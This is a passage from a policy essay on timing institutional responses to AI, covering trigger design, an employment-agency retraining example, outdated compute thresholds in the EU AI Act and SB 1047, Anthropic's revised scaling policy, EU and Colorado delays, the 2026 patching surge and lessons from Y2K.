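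Institutions often leave out the last of these, and temporary measures then tend to stay in place after they are needed. The veil of ignorance applies here too, because companies and unions will find it easier to agree on a threshold before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

### Capability, effects or incidents

The best indicator of when to act depends on the harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of RAND researchers, matches the timing of each policy to its subject. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that helps to design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Job policies can respond to observed effects such as layoffs and falling wages. Support for research should continue regardless of beliefs about timing.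 Besides capabilities and observed effects, a third possible indicator is incidents (accidents and near misses).

| Trigger based on | When it goes off | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Before widespread harm | A test score may not carry over to real conditions | Severe harm that a few users could cause |
| **Observed effects** | After the change has begun | Other causes can produce the same figures | Jobs, workload and public services |
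| **Incidents** | After something has gone wrong | The count depends on who reports | Frequent, limited failures |

Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but they can come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Incident reports also increase when reporting gets easier, much as GitHub's cataloguing inflated the count of software flaws. An agency that opens a new reporting channel should expect a jump in reports in the first year and set its threshold for acting after that.

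A slow response will come too late if it starts only after effects are observed. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build better unemployment insurance and retraining in advance. A government can then wait for layoffs before it spends the money.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use indicators to prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and two weeks of work is about 80 hours, so an institution that adopted this indicator today would have no good way to tell whether it had been met.

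Caution about automatic triggers is justified for drastic steps, but less so for modest ones. An automatic trigger can safely start a measure that is easy to reverse. For a measure that is hard to reverse, the trigger can instead force a decision, for example by requiring a minister to act within 30 days or publish the reasons for not acting.

Combining indicators also helps. Suppose two indicators each catch 80% of real changes and each give a false alarm in 10% of years without one, and their errors are independent. If either indicator can start the response, the institution catches 96% of real changes but has a 19% chance of a false alarm in a year without one. If both are required, it catches only 64% of real changes, but the chance of a false alarm falls to 1%. Either indicator should be enough for a reversible measure, while an irreversible one should usually require both, unless missing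 a real change would be catastrophic. If the indicators share a source, combining them helps less than in this example.

### A trigger for an employment agency

Suppose a public employment agency wants to offer retraining if AI displaces office workers. In a normal month it receives 2,000 new unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI and 8,000 from others. Claims from exposed occupations would also rise in a recession, so the agency measures how far they exceed a quarter of the other claims, which is the normal ratio.

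If a recession raises the other claims to 8,800, the agency expects 2,200 from exposed occupations. An actual count of 2,250 would be about 2% above that. If the other claims stay at 8,000 and exposed occupations produce 2,400, the count is 20% above the expected 2,000, and AI becomes a plausible cause.

| Part | The agency's trigger |
|---|---|
| **Indicator** | Excess claims from exposed occupations, averaged over each quarter |
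| **Threshold** | More than 10% |
| **Measurer** | The national statistics office, because the agency's budget grows when the trigger goes off |
| **Action** | Open 800 retraining places that colleges hold in reserve |
| **Deadline** | 60 days after the end of the quarter |
| **Standing down** | Stop admitting people once the excess is below 5% for two quarters in a row; those already enrolled finish |

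If the monthly excess normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%, the quarterly average has a standard deviation of about 5.8%. An ordinary quarter would then pass the threshold about one time in 24, or about one false alarm every six years. A real rise of 20% would set off the trigger in its first full quarter about 96% of the time. The lower threshold for standing down keeps the programme from switching on and off when the excess hovers around 10%.

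A real rise of 20% brings 400 extra claims a month. Suppose a quarter of those people, 100 a month, want retraining. When the courses open five months after the rise began, 500 people are waiting. The 300 places left after they enroll are enough for three more months. If the agency had to negotiate with colleges from scratch, that might take nine months instead of two, and 1,200 people would be waiting by the time the courses opened.

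Suppose colleges charge £200 a year to hold each place, or £160,000 in total. In a false alarm, the agency owes them a quarter of the £4,000 course fee for each empty place, or £800,000. Spread over six years, that comes to about £133,000 a year, so being ready costs just under £300,000 a year. If a real rise comes once in ten years, the agency pays about £2.9 million to shorten that queue by 700 people, or roughly £4,200 each, about the price of a course. Some ministries would think that too expensive, but they can weigh the cost against the shorter queue.

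The 800 places won't be enough if the rise continues. If the excess stays above 10% for three quarters, a second trigger could require the minister to decide within 30 days whether to extend income support. The legislature would have to approve the scheme in advance for that to work.

This design could miss new graduates who never find a first job, because they may not be entitled to claim. Young workers may be among the first whom AI affects, so the agency should also track how many people under 26 start work in exposed occupations each quarter.

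### Thresholds that go out of date

A trigger can fail because its indicator no longer measures what it used to. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The amount of computation is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, and in 2023 it was a fair guide to capability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls to about a third each year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold. Suppose a rule sets a fixed threshold for training computing. If both rates hold for three years, a developer can match a model trained at the threshold with a 27th of the computing, and the largest runs are about 90 times bigger. The threshold then misses some capable models and covers others that are no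 longer remarkable.

Cost thresholds have the same problem. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure excludes earlier research, but it is still far below the threshold. If the governor had signed the bill, California would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

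Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update such definitions. They accept that this makes the rules less accountable to voters, and that the fixed sum in SB 1047 was probably there to reassure start-ups. The EU's experience suggests that the power to update isn't enough. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers argue that their model should be exempt. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it.

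An expiry date would put more pressure on a regulator than an optional power to update a threshold. If the threshold lapsed after 18 months unless the regulator renewed or replaced it, the regulator would have to review it. Developers would have less certainty, and the regulator would need a fallback rule so that a missed deadline didn't leave every model uncovered.

### Commitments that competition undoes

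Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was among the best-known sets of triggers in AI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version from September 2023 set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, most clearly for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

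Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, governments moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company probably could not implement some of the safeguards for higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

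Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also promises to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

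The argument about competition is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing, and Anthropic admits that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. The argument could still be correct, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals take its place. The commitment looks weak in hindsight because Anthropic itself did the measuring, made the decision and stood to lose from a pause.

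Still, some of the triggers worked. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, as its policy required, and found the burden reasonable. It kept to its triggers when the required action was manageable and abandoned the one that could have stopped its business. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy.

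A law can solve part of this problem by binding every competitor in a country and having someone else do the measuring. But governments compete too, and the European Commission has the same worry about tightening its rules alone. A trigger is more likely to survive if an institution can bear the burden of acting alone, or if the most demanding step is required only when others take it too.

### Sharp reactions to old data

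Even a trigger that everyone obeys can do harm if it reacts strongly to old information. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 240 agents who gain by breaking rules and an authority that punishes them based on how much rule-breaking it saw some time earlier. When the authority sees little rule-breaking, it punishes less and the agents break more rules. By the time it punishes more, their behaviour may already have changed.

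Near the point where punishment and temptation balance, the mathematics behind the simulation reduces to a short rule. Let b be the rate at which the authority's pressure corrects a departure from balance, and Δ the age of its information. The system settles down if

b × Δ < π/2, or about 1.57

If a regulator's pressure corrects departures at a rate of 0.3 a month and its figures are four months old, b × Δ is 1.2 and any swings die away. If the figures are six months old, b × Δ is 1.8 and the swings grow until they reach a steady size. The regulator can restore stability by getting fresher figures or reacting more gently.

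The simulation results matched the rule's general direction. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were breaking the rules at some point in its second half. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, the share of runaways rose from 16% when the authority reacted gradually to 64% when it reacted very sharply. The term "runaway" is a slight overstatement, because rule-breaking rose and fell within limits and never took over completely.

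Results also depended on how the agents made decisions. Agents who responded only to the latest level of enforcement never ran away without a delay, but did so in 96% of runs once the delay reached eight steps. Agents who learned from past punishment ran away in 10% of runs without a delay and 66% with a delay of 20 steps. Agents who ignored enforcement never ran away.

The agents are invented and have three possible actions, so the percentages don't describe any real regulator. The last result does help show which policies are risky. Companies watch what regulators enforce and adjust, so a rule that switches between leniency and severity based on old data could produce swings. Claimants probably don't time their appeals by the number of caseworkers, so a tribunal that hires too sharply may waste money but is unlikely to cause such swings.

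Smoothing the data reduces false alarms but makes the information older. On the day the quarter ends, the employment agency's quarterly average describes conditions that are, on average, already six weeks old.

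## Correcting a response that came too early or too late

Triggers and staged measures make bad timing less likely, but an institution will still sometimes respond too early or too late. The sooner it notices, the less harm the mistake does. But each sign of bad timing can also have another cause.

| Sign | Error it suggests | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the new powers | Too early | The regulator lacks staff, or companies comply because the powers exist |
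| New products fall outside the rules | Too early | Legislators described the technology too narrowly |
| Companies have no technical standards to follow | Too early | The standards bodies started late or worked slowly |
| Queues keep growing | Too late | The institution lost staff or a contractor, as NIST did with its vulnerability database |
| Staff depend on emergency measures | Too late | Something happened that nobody could have foreseen |
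| Temporary exemptions become permanent | Too late | Legislators decided that covering old cases wasn't worth the cost |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few practices and set detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules before agreeing on the Act in December 2023.

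The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Before the high-risk duties began, the European Commission asked to postpone them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) of 19 November. The Brussels Times reported a provisional deal the following May, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendment on 16 June. The table gives the dates in the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

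| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment that delayed the first high-risk duties by 16 months took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun. It arrived "at the very last minute", according to the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Until June, companies could not be sure the delay would be voted through, so they had to either keep paying to prepare or stop and risk being unprepared if the vote failed.

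### Whether the law was early or its standards were late

The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act itself is the problem, because it over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly bought time. If so, the same trouble will return in December 2027. The late rules for general-purpose models fit Leicht's argument that comprehensive AI laws are premature. So does the new ban on intimate images, which legislators added partly because tools for making them had spread since they adopted the Act.

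The legislators gave a different explanation in the amendment's recitals, the statements of reasons at the start of an EU law. They blamed delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities. A standard tells a company what it must do to meet a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

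Late standards are the better explanation for the postponement. The high-risk duties have never applied to anyone, so there is little evidence yet on whether they are too demanding. Raposo could still be right about them. If companies have had finished standards for a year by December 2027 and still can't comply at a reasonable cost, the duties themselves are too demanding.

Legislators should rewrite the law if it is wrong, but finish the standards if the problem is that they are late. The amendment mostly follows the second course. It moves the dates and keeps the main duties, though it narrows them somewhat, for example by tightening the definition of a safety component.

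The Commission had first proposed something close to a trigger. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the dates in the table at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies can't interpret and postponing them again.

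### Systems that stay outside the rules

Postponing a rule can also mean that it never covers some systems. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. SpringLex's *Article 111*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives the original cut-off as 2 August 2026. The amended article ties the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules, so postponing those rules also postponed the cut-off.

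According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, a company that lawfully put even one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without certification as long as the design doesn't change.

The exemption has limits. The Act's bans apply to old systems too, and providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), an article from April, gives this deadline as the end of 2030, but the final text has the August date. Systems that only private companies use have no final deadline.

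Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay exempt from it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have a reason to launch their riskiest systems first, because the Act imposes the most duties on those.

Exempt systems accumulate during a postponement. If companies launch 50 new high-risk systems a month, a 16-month postponement adds 16 × 50 = 800 exempt systems. If 3% of those remaining change significantly or leave the market each month after the cut-off, about 385 are still exempt two years later (800 × 0.97^24).

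The number of exempt systems may fall faster than that, because AI products change often and a company that replaces the model inside its hiring software may well lose the exemption. But the exemption also gives the company a reason to keep an old design, which would leave job applicants facing an outdated system that nobody has checked. There is no evidence yet that companies are rushing products to market to qualify. The EU could find out by requiring them to register exempt systems, and could end the problem by giving private users a final deadline too.

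### Two shorter reversals

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later without applying it. Before signing the law, Governor Jared Polis had asked the legislature to revise it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes the delays, failed amendments and federal lawsuit that followed.

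The replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops the old law's risk management programmes and impact assessments. Organisations must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain it, and the person can ask for human review. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

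Colorado may be about to repeat part of its mistake. The state published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October, less than three months before the law applies. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise isn't binding. The Chamber's objection to the timing is fair, although its view of the burden should be discounted somewhat because it represents businesses that would like a weaker law.

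New York City's schools reversed their decision much faster. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, the city's education department blocked it on school devices and networks, citing harm to learning and doubts about its accuracy. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and wrote on the education news site Chalkbeat that the department had overlooked the technology's potential out of fear.

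The ban did little good, since pupils could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones. It also did little lasting harm, because schools had built nothing that depended on it and the department could lift it without a vote. A short block while teachers worked out some guidance would have been easy to defend, but the department made the mistake of announcing the ban without an end date.

### The patching rush of autumn 2026

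Institutions that responded late had to hurry this autumn. Many had put off replacing old software for years, so this year's surge in newly found flaws left them with a lot to fix at once. Britain's NCSC told organisations in May to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave" (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier (Observer, *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do*, 2026).

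Then several large systems failed within a week. The table combines Observer's account with WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

| November | What failed | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A defect in a network fix, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity | Unknown, as Microsoft hasn't explained what the fix was for |
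| 13 | US air traffic communications, which grounded flights for over four hours | A new router flooded the network while a contractor was replacing copper lines | None stated |
| 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None stated |
| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 | An internal classified network at the NSA | Routine maintenance | Direct, according to the director of national intelligence |

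That director, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up after patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. He also told Congress there was no sign the outages were related, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that the push to fix flaws was the main cause of the outages, but said there was "no smoking-gun explanation", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

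Only one of the five outages has been directly linked to patching, which is weak evidence that patching caused the cluster. None of these reports compares the number of outages in November with the number in an ordinary month, and journalists were looking for more outages after the first one. Two members of Congress have proposed a board to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, which might settle the question. The board would be part of CISA, which lost about a third of its staff last year, according to OhmyNews' *미 "IT 장애 일상화 우려" 속 CISA 수장 지명자 '1·6 공격 부인'*.

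Still, so many patches are likely to cause extra failures. Suppose each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one failure is about 6% with 63 patches in a month, and about 71% with 1,235.

Overwork probably makes each fix less safe too. Observer's columnist, who works with technology executives, says the same people are handling emergency patches, existing projects and new AI projects, and nobody tells them which comes first. He thinks this pressure contributed to some of the outages but has no inside knowledge of any of them.

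Some organisations had added staff well before November. Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to work alongside 3,000 employees, and the contractors were still there in October, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, expects the work to shrink once the existing flaws are fixed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security disagrees in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*, because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the number of patches had peaked, but this is a single opinion about part of the software industry.

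### An order for recovery

An institution that has fallen behind can usually recover fastest in five steps:

1. Stop new work from arriving, where it can.
2. Rank the waiting work by harm.
3. Write off openly what it will never do.
4. Add temporary capacity.
5. Redesign the process.

The tribunal that waited a year shows why the order of the steps matters. It has 1,200 appeals waiting, receives 1,100 a month and decides 1,000. If it goes straight to the fourth step and hires 20 temporary caseworkers, each deciding ten appeals a month, it will decide 1,200 a month. The backlog will fall by 100 a month and take a year to clear.

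Suppose the tribunal first asks the benefits office to correct its most common errors, and the corrections prevent 60 appeals a month. The benefits office also agrees to concede 200 waiting appeals over sums smaller than the cost of deciding them. The backlog is now 1,000 appeals, and 1,040 new ones arrive each month. The same 20 caseworkers reduce the backlog by 160 a month and clear it in a little over six months.

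**Stopping the inflow** can shut out people who need help. A tribunal that made its appeal form harder to complete would receive fewer appeals, but it would lose claimants who struggle with forms, including those with strong cases. Correcting errors at the source is safer. A company behind on patches could reduce its inflow by pausing new projects, though this would annoy the people waiting for them.

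**Ranking** can go wrong if cases are ranked badly or if routine cases never reach the front. For patches, ranking also determines how much testing each fix gets. The Straits Times reports that attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws published this year. Suppose a company can spend ten days testing a fix, which cuts the chance of a £1 million outage from 2% to 0.5% and saves £15,000 on average. A break-in would cost £5 million. If the daily chance of a break-in through the flaw is 0.1%, the ten-day delay costs £50,000 on average, so the company should install the fix at once. If the daily chance is 0.001%, the delay costs £500 on average, so the company should test first.

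**Writing work off** shifts the burden to somebody else. If the benefits office concedes small claims, taxpayers pay for them, and more people may appeal over small sums. The institution should publish what it has dropped and why, so that the people affected can look for help elsewhere. A silent write-off is worse because nobody can object to it or count it. Legislators stated the AI Act's exemption for some systems openly, but it comes close to a silent write-off because nobody has to report which systems benefit.

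Temporary staff need training from the experienced people who are already busiest. They may also see sensitive information. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that Bank of America's list of flaws shows where its defences are weak, and that 1,000 outsiders now work from it. If the queue shrinks, managers may lose interest in the redesign and keep paying for temporary help.

**Redesign** comes last because it takes the longest, competes for the same staff, and has to handle what the earlier steps reveal. But planning should begin early if the lead time is long, as with the tribunal's 24-month filing system. Redesign can also cause a breakdown, as when work to replace outdated equipment stopped the American flights.

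newmoney's *Κυβερνοασφάλεια* reports advice from Greece's cybersecurity authority that reduces this last risk. The authority tells organisations to install changes on a few systems before the rest, and to keep current backups and a tested way of returning to the old version. Until they can fix a flaw, they should limit the affected system's exposure. Each change takes longer this way, but an organisation that can undo a bad change in an hour can risk making more changes.

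### Why early action is hard to judge afterwards

Queues and outages are evidence that a response came too late. It is harder to tell whether an early response was needed, because no harm occurs either when the response works or when the danger was never real.

Suppose an institution thinks there is an even chance that a harm is coming, and its preparation would prevent that harm nine times in ten. It prepares, and no harm occurs. The probability that the threat was real is now

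(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

So the quiet outcome has moved the institution's estimate only from 50% to 47%. An institution that prepares better learns even less from a quiet outcome.

An institution that prepared for a threat and came to no harm learns more from others that didn't prepare. Suppose it thinks there was a 50% chance that the threat was real, and that a real threat would have hurt an unprepared neighbour nine times in ten. If the neighbour was also unharmed, the probability that the threat was real falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. This assumes that the neighbour was equally exposed. If there is an even chance that it wasn't exposed at all, the probability falls only to 35%.

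The year-2000 problem is the best-known case. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate or stop. The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion. Only scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000.

Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on preparing for the Y2K bug and also had few serious problems. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been wasteful, and that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare, yet the Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems on the first working day of 2000, roughly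 the normal number.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Countries that spent little generally relied less on computers and started late enough to use repairs that others had developed and tested. Small businesses mostly ran standard software, which its makers had corrected. Both groups may have avoided problems partly because others had paid for the repairs.

Some failures also show that the danger was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer with a date error miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Some received false reassurance, and four of them had babies with the condition. The error went unnoticed for months.

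On this evidence, early repair was probably right for banks, power companies and hospitals, where a failure could spread or go unnoticed, but checking every office computer probably wasn't, since someone could have fixed any that failed on the day. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion in spending was justified, because few organisations recorded what their repairs had prevented.

### Records for judging timing

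An institution can avoid that problem only by keeping records from the start, since people's memories of what they expected tend to shift once they know the outcome. It should record:

- the date of the decision and the evidence available then
- the probability it gave to a lasting change, and the harm it expected if it did nothing
- the options it rejected, with reasons
- the cost it expected, and later the actual cost
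- each problem it found while preparing, with an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had fixed it
- what happened to similar institutions that acted later or not at all

Some of these estimates can come from tests. In 1999 an engineer could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock forward to 2000 and see what broke. A security team can try an attack on an unpatched copy of its own software. The tribunal can introduce a new procedure in a few offices at a time, in random order, and compare those offices with the ones that don't have it yet.

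The records should let a reviewer judge the decision separately from the result. The security agency in the earlier example should act whenever the chance of disaster is above about 4%. If it acts whenever the chance is 5%, there will be no disaster in 95 cases out of 100 on average, but the agency will have been right to act every time. An auditor who saw only the outcomes would conclude that it had overreacted in nearly every case.

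A single decision is weak evidence of how good an institution's judgement is. If an institution gave each of ten surges a 70% chance of lasting, about seven should have lasted, but anything from five to nine would be unsurprising. Most institutions will take years to collect even ten such decisions, so tribunals or regulators with similar work would learn faster by pooling their records.
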